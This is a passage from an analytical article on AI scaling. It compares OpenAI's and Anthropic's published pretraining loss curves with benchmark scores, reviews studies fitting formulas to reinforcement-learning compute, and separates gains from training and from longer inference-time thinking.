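| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's of 0.732 therefore don't show that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. The choice of unit alone can produce a gap this large. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 0.8 per token is 0.2 per byte for the same model on the same text.

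Comparing the levels that base models have reached requires a shared test, and so far only Microsoft has taken one. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokeniser, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, placed the model near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi.

Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenAI's stayed flat from 2023. Anthropic's flat stretch covers three Sonnet models released over eight months. Its loss next fell by 0.029, at an unknown point in the fourteen months before Mythos Preview. From April to November 2026 it fell at about 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times the average pace between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up too, but much less sharply than OpenAI's.

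### What levelled off

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped producing gains. He argues that it was merely boring, while RL and the software around the models got the attention. The 2026 results support his view that pretraining could still improve. But OpenAI's loss did level off between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, before falling later.

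OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the return on pretraining compute also declined faster than the scaling law predicts, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, a flat stretch could mean that OpenAI used more compute and got little improvement, or that it didn't use much more compute on each model.

The later models allow a rough calculation for GPT-4.5. The unreleased model has reached a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's test set, so the floor can be no higher than that, and GPT-4o was at least 0.172 above it. GPT-4.5 closed 0.028 of that distance, or at most 16 per cent. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, closing 16 per cent takes about 2.7 times the compute. If OpenAI used far more than 2.7 times GPT-4o's compute on GPT-4.5, the loss fell less than the formula predicts. But the formula describes web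 text, and its exponents may not hold for code. GPT-4o may also have had better data or methods than a comparison based only on compute assumes.

### Why the largest runs paused

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to continue making its models larger, but this did not pay off commercially. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

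A much larger run was barely possible at the time. Leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia's later H100 was roughly three times as good, so a run a hundred times the size would have needed about 800,000 H100s for a similar period, well above OpenAI's entire stock. By one estimate, 44 per cent of the company's compute went to serving users, and the rest also had to cover experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would have required capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year.

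For a while, OpenAI could also use RL on existing base models to get gains comparable to those from more pretraining, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and it was under pressure to release something better soon. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, wrote that reasoning first had to "catch up to log-linear returns". He meant that developers would spend on RL until its easy gains were gone, after which pretraining would be worth the price again. Epoch AI's researchers expected the growth in post-training compute to become unsustainable after little more than a year.

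On this account, the pause reflects relative costs and a shortage of chips, and is not evidence that larger runs had stopped working. xAI's Grok 4 is a partial counterexample, because it was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" without the algorithms its competitors had developed.

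The loss started falling again before giant training runs resumed. You did not expect another run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A model's total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of its ability than its loss is. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only to a smaller degree to automation, although AI has helped design its most recent models.

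### Holding the loss constant

OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss stayed flat, as Kaplan shows by comparing four that the company released within a year of one another.

| Compared with GPT-4o | Change in loss | Change in AECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0 | +15.5 |
| o3 | −0.002 | +22 |
| GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | +10 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points while loss fell by 0.028, or about 0.36 points per 0.001. At that rate, o3's slightly lower loss would account for less than one point of its 22-point gain. To get the whole gain from lower loss, OpenAI would have needed a base model with a loss of about 0.842, which it did not reach until 2026.

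The Claude models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Most of the gain came with 3.7, the first Claude that could produce a long chain of thought before answering.

These comparisons are a serious problem for the single law, S = f(L), because it gives two models with equal loss the same score. The law could explain o1's 15.5 extra points only if f were so steep that a fall in average loss too small to appear in three decimals produced them. That is possible if reasoning steps are rare in the test text, as the arithmetic on long tasks showed. But GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 and scores 12 points less, so the score would also have to fall over some range as loss falls. That would mean better prediction makes a model worse at reasoning, which nobody proposes.

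A second reversal occurs among Anthropic's 2026 models. The company's unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). The score gain per unit of loss reduction also varies widely. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points more than Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.011 lower.

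The timing doesn't fit the single law either. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the ECI became about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. That was more than a year before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that the loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

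We can check this against the AECI scores. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141. At GPT-4.5's ratio of points gained to loss reduced, the score would have risen by 50 points. It rose by 27, even though OpenAI had also had a year and a half to improve its RL. Part of the shortfall may be because the index works less well near the top of its range. GPT-4.5 may also have gained some of its 10 points from something other than its lower loss.

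### Doubts about the comparison

That last possibility is likely. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and OpenAI had improved its post-training in the meantime, so the lower loss probably contributed less than the full 10 points. This makes the contrast with o1 and o3 stronger. But GPT-4.5 never received the RL that made o1 and o3 reasoning models, so its low score shows what a better base achieves without that training and is little evidence of what the same base could have achieved with it.

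Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base, their matching loss of 0.904 is automatic and the gain must have come after pretraining. A new base could have been better at mathematics but no better at predicting OpenAI's code. o3's loss differs by 0.002, so its base had probably changed a little. Developers can also change the reported loss without changing the finished model much, so models with equal losses may not be equally good. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this, including using a different schedule for lowering the learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter adjustment) at the end of training, or using test data in an unfamiliar format.

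Even so, a hidden improvement in the base would have to be large. o1 gained one and a half times as much as GPT-4.5 did, and GPT-4.5 came from OpenAI's biggest pretraining effort of the period. It would be odd if a base with no measurable advantage on code had improved more than that. For the three Sonnets, the same coincidence would have to occur at a second company with a different test set.

The test set is small, which Thezvi says OpenAI admits, but this is a lesser worry. If losses on individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss has a standard error of 0.002 over a million tokens and 0.02 over 10,000. Differences between two models are more precise, because the same tokens have high losses for both. Even if o1's true loss were 0.02 below GPT-4o's, that would explain only about 7 of o1's 15.5 points at GPT-4.5's rate.

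The choice of code matters more than the amount. Roberts and colleagues found with small models that developers can lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training mix, without making the model better in general. Raschka gives this decision as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. The 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss on code may therefore overstate how much its base models improved at other things, and the earlier plateau may hide progress in areas such as mathematics.

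OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A tokeniser that splits the same code into fewer pieces leaves more to predict in each piece, so the loss per token goes up. If GPT-4o's tokeniser used 3 per cent fewer tokens, its 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. That would be an improvement of roughly 0.03 that doesn't show on the chart, more than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. The plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is therefore the least certain part of the series. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 as long as OpenAI kept the new tokeniser. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte instead, which would remove the problem.

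The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Anthropic's figures are some evidence against this, since they come from different data and also show a flat stretch followed by a faster fall. But they leave the steepness of the fall uncertain. Anthropic's loss began falling about 2.4 times faster, compared with 7 times for OpenAI's, so some of OpenAI's acceleration could be specific to its test set. If so, the slow rise in ECI in 2026 would no longer be evidence against the single law, but the comparisons at equal loss, which come from 2024 and 2025, still would be.

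AECI scores should also be compared only within a company, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available configuration. The reasoning models wrote long chains of thought during the tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answered more directly. The 22 points therefore combine what o3 learned from RL with what it gained by using more inference compute on each question.

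### Abilities at particular losses

Pachocki still regards loss as the best single guide to what models can do. OpenAI's article matches levels of loss with abilities:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
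| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot name |

His strongest evidence is from mathematics, because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they began solving them one after another. This sudden start resembles the threshold that Du and colleagues found for school mathematics.

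Du and colleagues, however, had many models at each loss, of different sizes and amounts of training, whereas OpenAI has one line of products. Its base models, RL methods, tools and inference budgets all improved together, which is the basis of thezvi's objection. The jump in mathematics would also appear on a chart against RL compute or date. Pachocki also matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. He says it was not clear in advance that they would appear at those levels, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Since the entry for 0.68 to 0.70 names no ability, almost any advance at that level would seem to confirm it.

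OpenAI could test the claim by giving the 0.76 base model only the RL it used in 2025, and giving its 2025 base model the newest RL. If the loss matters most, the 0.76 model should solve open problems and the 2025 model should fail. Microsoft's result offers another test. MAI-2 Base and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar losses on the same code, so they should have similar abilities if they get similar RL and inference compute.

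Pachocki's view and Kaplan's numbers can both be right. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4's lower loss could have made chain of thought worth training, and RL could then have raised scores for two years while the loss hardly moved.

### The hypotheses that remain

The strict form of the single law fails, at least for loss measured on code. A looser form, in which unmeasured improvements to the base models raised the scores, is still possible, but only if two companies made the same hidden advance. The other three hypotheses all allow scores to rise while loss stays constant.

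A one-time step could explain o1's 15.5-point gain. It less easily explains the further 6.5 points that o3 gained four months later at nearly the same loss, although a step may take more than one release to complete. Two reasoning models are too few to show whether the gains were continuing or running out, and OpenAI has not published the difference in RL compute between the two models in this comparison.

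The separate and dependent curves predict different scores for a model missing from both companies' figures, one with GPT-4.5's base, o3's RL and the same inference budget. If the two gains add up, as the separate curve requires, that model would score about 159, which is GPT-4o's 127 plus 10 for the better base and 22 for the RL training. A score well above 159 would mean that a better base makes RL more productive.

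## Fitting a curve to reinforcement-learning compute

The 6.5-point gain from o1 to o3 could be part of a continuing rise or the end of a one-time jump. Several groups have directly measured how performance changes as a single model gets more RL. They used models far smaller than OpenAI's, and they disagree about which formula fits the results.

### How to measure the curve

The experimenters take a large set of problems with checkable answers, set some aside and train the model on the rest. At regular intervals they test it on the problems they set aside and record the pass rate, the share of its answers that are correct. A single training run therefore gives a curve of pass rate against compute. They fit a formula to the early part of the run, use it to predict the pass rate at higher compute, and check whether the later scores match.

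The largest published study of this kind is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, in this case an Nvidia GB200). Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters that they had briefly trained on worked solutions. They then gave it RL on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, minus 1,000 that they held out. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The researchers left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, because scores rise differently during the first pass through the problems. They describe the rest with a log-sigmoid, a curve that looks like a stretched S when the compute axis is logarithmic:

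R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the asymptote, or ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀. B sets how steep the rise is. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is 81 times if B is 1 and nine times if B is 2.

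Other researchers use two simpler formulas. In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the remaining failures:

1 − R = K·C^(−k)

In a log-linear law, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/Cref)

Here K, k, b and Cref are fitted constants. The power law approaches a perfect score, and the log-linear law has no limit.

### Why the middle of a curve hides its ceiling

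Suppose that the true curve is a log-sigmoid with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.80, B = 1 and Cmid = 10. It gives pass rates of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.65 at C = 3, 10 and 30. An experimenter who has only these three measurements could draw other curves exactly through the outer two and compare them with the middle one:

| Compute C | True curve, ceiling 0.80 | Log-linear | Power law | Log-sigmoid with ceiling 1.00 |
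|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.526 | 0.481 |
| 30 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.813 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| 1,000 | 0.794 | 1.124 | 0.867 | 0.963 |

The log-linear law matches the middle measurement almost perfectly, but it predicts 0.81 at C = 100, where the true value is 0.745, and 1.12 at C = 1,000, which is impossible for a pass rate. Choosing the right formula doesn't solve the problem, because the log-sigmoid in the last column misses the middle measurement by only two points even though its ceiling is 1.00 instead of 0.80. Two points is about the standard error of a pass rate of one half on a test of 500 problems with one answer each.

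The slope of a log-sigmoid at its midpoint depends on the product (A − R₀)·B, so a high ceiling with a small B can have the same slope as a lower ceiling with a larger B. The curves separate only where they bend, so an experimenter can't determine the ceiling from the middle of the curve. Doubling the highest measured compute to C = 60 doesn't help much, because the true curve gives 0.71 there and the log-linear law gives 0.74.

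A pass rate also has a ceiling by construction, because it can't exceed 1. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, we can rearrange the log-sigmoid as

R/(1 − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

If the fitted ceiling is 100 per cent, the odds of success follow an ordinary power law with no upper limit, even though the pass rate flattens. A curve that levels off near 100 per cent may therefore show only that the test has too few hard problems. A ceiling well below 100 per cent is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The model may lack the ability, the training method may be poor, the limit on answer length may be too low, or the answer key may contain mistakes.

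### Which training choices moved the ceiling

The same model can have different ceilings under different training methods. These are some of the constants that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their larger runs, with ScaleRL as the name of their preferred method:

| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same, with longer answers | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
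| Same as the first, with batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| ScaleRL on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Joint mathematics and code training, mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Joint mathematics and code training, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

The researchers repeated the standard run three times and estimated an error margin of 0.02 on A. The gains from longer answers and larger batches exceed that margin, but both changes slow progress at first. With longer answers, the model needs more than four times the compute to make half its gain. An experimenter with a small compute budget would have rejected both, although both give better results in the end. Longer answers also use more inference compute, so the gain from them doesn't come from RL alone.

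Numerical precision also made a large difference. Different programs generate the answers and update the model, and rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a common training objective, with either of two newer ones (CISPO and GSPO) also raised the ceiling by a large margin. By contrast, changing how the objective averages over answers, normalises rewards or penalises length mostly changed how much compute the model needed to approach the ceiling.

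This division between ceiling and efficiency is less firm than the abstract suggests. The researchers made the early comparisons in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They later took the finished method, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings then agreed to within the 0.02 margin, including those of the versions without the higher precision or the newer objective. The paper is also inconsistent about the scheme for passing updated parameters to the chips that generate answers, which is an efficiency choice in the abstract but is listed in an appendix among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

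A plateau can also mean that training has broken down. A method modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues link such failures to the share of answers that hit the length limit. With their smaller batch size, performance usually fell once that share reached 10 to 15 per cent, and it did not recover without intervention.

These results offer evidence both for and against the one-time step hypothesis. Under any fixed method, the gains fade. Based on the constants in the table, the standard run had made 97 per cent of its total gain after 16,000 GPU-hours. But a developer who improves the method, lengthens the answers or enlarges the batch moves to a new curve with a higher ceiling. A series of such moves could look like one steady rise, even if every curve flattened early.

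### How well the largest run was predicted

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, with the larger batch size. Khatri and colleagues fitted their formula to the scores from the first 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The scores from the second half of the run closely followed the extended curve.

They also tried a power law with an adjustable ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is another constant. Fitted to the same stretch, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the scores were levelling off near 0.65. When the researchers started the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the log-sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The two formulas give similar curves far above Cmid, so the power law gives the right ceiling only when it is fitted to late data, which a forecaster would not have yet.

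This is good evidence for the log-sigmoid, but the test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. The fitted curve puts the model at 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about three percentage points. The Scout run was a somewhat harder test. The researchers fitted that curve up to 16,000 hours and followed it to 45,000, as it rose from 90 to 98 per cent of the total gain. Both fits already included most of the bend. Neither shows that the formula can be used to estimate a ceiling from data below the midpoint, which would be necessary to forecast a method that still has most of its gains ahead.

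The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The model also improved on AIME 2024, a separate mathematics competition, as training compute increased. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stagnated while the score on the held-out problems kept rising. A curve fitted to the held-out problems can therefore overstate how much the model's reasoning has improved in general.

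### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model as well as the RL compute. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They use "test loss" to mean the failure rate, 1 − R, which has nothing to do with pretraining loss. Their formula is the power law above with an exponent that depends on the number of parameters, N:

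k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k, called learning efficiency, grows with model size but levels off at a limit, Kmax. N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. For the models without instruction training, one fit gave Kmax = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. With those constants, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes 10 per cent of the remaining failures at 7 billion parameters, 20 per cent at 32 billion and 23 per cent at 72 billion. The limit for an infinitely large model is 27 per cent. Halving the failure rate of the 72-billion model would take about 430 times the RL compute.

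The formula gave a good estimate of how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would improve when it was fitted only to models of up to 32 billion parameters. It also predicted the later steps of a run from the early ones. The fits had R² values above 0.99, so the formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data it was fitted to.

But this power law implies that every model would eventually solve every problem given enough compute. With the fitted constants, halving the smallest model's failure rate would take more than 10⁶⁰ times the compute, so the predicted perfect score has no practical meaning. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an alternative formula, an S-shaped curve with a separate limit for each model size. When fitted to the first 30 per cent of each run, it also predicted the rest closely. Their data therefore do not show whether performance has a ceiling.

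They repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted, and they conclude that the RL process governs the scaling, rather than anything specific to the base model's architecture. The constants differed, though, with Kmax between 0.07 and 0.09 for Llama and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the comparable Qwen models. According to the fits to each model's own early training, ten times the compute would remove about 16 per cent of the largest Llama's failures and 21 per cent of the largest Qwen's. A shared formula with different constants is weak evidence for a common law, especially when other formulas fit just as well.

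The runs also used little compute, reaching about 10²⁰ FLOP, several thousand times less than Chinchilla's pretraining. The models improved mainly at mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Training could reuse each problem up to 25 times without a clear loss in performance, but the models overfitted at 100 repetitions. A shortage of new problems therefore need not stop RL compute from growing.

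### Two formulas on the same run

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as at step 200.

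Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers report an average R² above 0.99 for both, although values for individual benchmarks ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99. Both formulas extrapolated well to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in programming and planning.

After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law. The model that also trained on programming levelled off, as the log-sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing amount. Both runs used the same base model and RL method, so a modest change in the training problems was enough to change which formula fit better.

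The individual constants were unstable. B ranged from 0.39 to 1.71 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours. Measuring it in training steps changed B from 1.71 to 3.05 for one benchmark, because answers grow longer during training and later steps take more GPU-hours. For the second model's programming score, the same change of unit lowered the fitted ceiling from 0.485 to 0.380. For the first model's programming score, the fit put the midpoint at about 20,000 steps, although the run lasted only 350. They warn that the data hardly constrain that midpoint.

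They also suggest why both formulas fit. In their mathematical model, RL makes a language model more likely to choose solution strategies that work, even if it learns no new ones. Over a narrow range of compute, both a log-sigmoid and a straight line in log compute closely approximate the resulting rise in the score. The error shrinks with the square of the range's width, measured by how much the probability of choosing a working strategy changes. We should therefore expect a very good fit over a short range under either law, so we can't use such a fit to tell whether the improvement will continue.

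### What the laboratories have shown

The runs that matter most for the industry's progress are much larger, and companies have published very little about them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of o1, reported that performance improved consistently with more RL compute and more time spent thinking. Two charts showed AIME accuracy rising, one with each kind of compute. The compute axes were logarithmic but had no values, so a reader can't tell whether they covered a factor of ten or a thousand. This makes it impossible to calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute or compare the curve with anyone else's.

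OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", as quoted in the blog post *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024). This is an early version of the claim that reasoning has its own scaling law. OpenAI did not name the constraints and said it was still investigating them. It also disclosed so little about the method that the post's description of it, as a search through branching solutions, is a guess.

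The Decoder reported that Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's gains to a larger scale of RL. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, though OpenAI has not published the exact amounts. If RL produced the whole difference in score between the two models, the gain was at most 6.5 points per tenfold increase, but two models are not enough to determine the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues also cite xAI for a similar increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but xAI's statement does not include a curve of scores against compute.

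By DeepSeek's figures, training the reasoning model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning (RL) directly from a base model took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the base model. At that share, RL compute could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, once reasoning training takes up a large share of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Companies therefore had only a short period to test the curve over several tenfold increases in RL compute at low cost.

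Meta's April announcement of Muse Spark was one of the few disclosures of 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, it reports log-linear gains in training scores as the number of RL steps increased. Training scores are weaker evidence than scores on unseen problems, because a model can improve on problems by repeating them. The change in B also shows that steps and compute are not interchangeable.

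The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year cover only pretraining, so they don't show how scores change with RL compute. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that limits on pretraining could push developers to rely more heavily on RL. He evidently thinks RL can still produce gains. His opinion is informed, but a published chart of scores against RL compute would be much better evidence.

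### What would count as a separate law

A separate scaling law for reasoning should have the same form across base models, kinds of task and laboratories. Its exponents should also agree or vary predictably, but so far they do neither. In Khatri and colleagues' joint training run, the exponent B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. At those values, the same model would need about nine times the compute to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total gain in mathematics, and about 56 times in code.

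Exponents from different formulas aren't comparable. Far above the midpoint, B measures how fast a score approaches its fitted ceiling, while Tan and colleagues' k measures how fast it approaches 100 per cent. A B of 1.7 and a k of 0.1 could describe very similar scores. Researchers would have to fit the same formula to all the data, with compute in the same unit, to tell whether two laboratories had found the same law.

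A scaling law for RL needn't have the same constants everywhere, because the constants of pretraining laws also depend on the data and the tokeniser. But developers can fit a pretraining law to small models and use it to plan much larger ones. Tan and colleagues took a modest step in that direction with their prediction for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, though their result for Llama shows that the constants don't carry over to another family. Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference between families. Training with the same mathematics problems and the same RL method raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 14 to 33 per cent, but raised Gemma-3-12B-IT's only from 26 to 28. The Gemma model had already been through instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining quality.

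The predictions also need to cover a much larger increase in compute. Published tests extend the compute by a factor of two or three, mostly after the curve has started to flatten. In a convincing test, researchers would fix the training method, fit the curve while the score was still rising steeply, and publish a prediction for 30 or 100 times the compute before continuing the run. They would use several base models and problems hard enough to keep the score well below 100 per cent, including some problems from outside the training collection. If the score levelled off early on every base model, that would favour the one-time step only if better methods no longer raised the ceiling.

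## Separating better training from longer thinking

o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o came partly from better training and partly from the longer answers that reasoning models write. A curve of scores against RL compute can mix the two in the same way, since answers grew longer during Cheng and colleagues' training runs.

Switching off a reasoning model's thinking does not separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the length by another 10 to 20. The analysis attributes roughly equal shares of the improvement to reasoning training and longer thinking, but the training share includes any gain from the extra tokens the model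 wrote with thinking off.

### Ways to spend compute on a question

Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a model can revise its answer several times. A developer can also sample many answers and keep the most common one, or the one that a verifier (a second model trained to judge solutions) scores highest. In a search, the verifier scores partial solutions, and the model continues only the promising ones. An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and controls what information it keeps between steps.

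In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods under controlled conditions. They tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 high-school competition math problems, allowing up to 256 answers per problem. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model was right.

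At small budgets, beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions at each step, clearly beat picking the best of N complete answers. At large budgets it often did worse, because it began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, such as very short ones or ones padded with repetitive steps. On easy problems, more search lowered accuracy. Revising answers in sequence narrowly beat sampling them independently. Without a way to select the best attempt, however, the revising model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

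Snell and colleagues matched or nearly matched the best-of-N score with a quarter of the compute by choosing the method according to problem difficulty. That figure excludes the compute needed to estimate difficulty. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress.

They also compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times its size that answered once. Per token, pretraining takes about three times as much compute as inference. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both models train on the same tokens, the small model can therefore use

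M + 3(M − 1) · D_pre/D_inf

times its normal inference compute before it costs as much overall. D_pre is the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will generate over its working life. For M = 14, the allowance is 258 times the normal amount if the model generates 0.16 tokens for every pretraining token, but only 16 times if it generates 22. The small model tended to win on easy and medium problems when the allowance was large. The larger one won on the hardest problems, and more generally when use was heavy. Extra thinking therefore replaced pretraining only on problems the small model could already sometimes solve.

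Later studies found larger effects, but no method that works everywhere. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen strategy, beat one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. The best strategy depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no strategy that was always best.

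### The equal-budget comparison

To tell how much of a gain comes from better training and how much from longer thinking, we need to compare an old and a new model built on the same base, using the same tasks and harness. We run both at several budgets and record the tokens they actually use. *SETS* (2025) defines a suitable curve for the results, which plots the best score that any setting reaches within each budget. If the models differ in size, the budget should be in FLOP or dollars, because a token from a larger model takes more compute.

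Suppose that the old model normally uses T₀ tokens and the new one T₁. The gain then splits into two parts:

S_new(T₁) − S_old(T₀) = [S_new(T₀) − S_old(T₀)] + [S_new(T₁) − S_new(T₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from better training, measured as the gap between the curves at the old budget. The second is the gain from thinking longer, measured along the new model's curve.

In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* applied this to Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, using Epoch AI's scores for 3.7 at several token budgets. Ord had to assume that 3.6 was the base for 3.7. Kaplan later published nearly identical pretraining losses for the two models, which fit that assumption. If Anthropic had also improved the base, the share of the gains due to RL would be even smaller.

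| Benchmark | Higher curve | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

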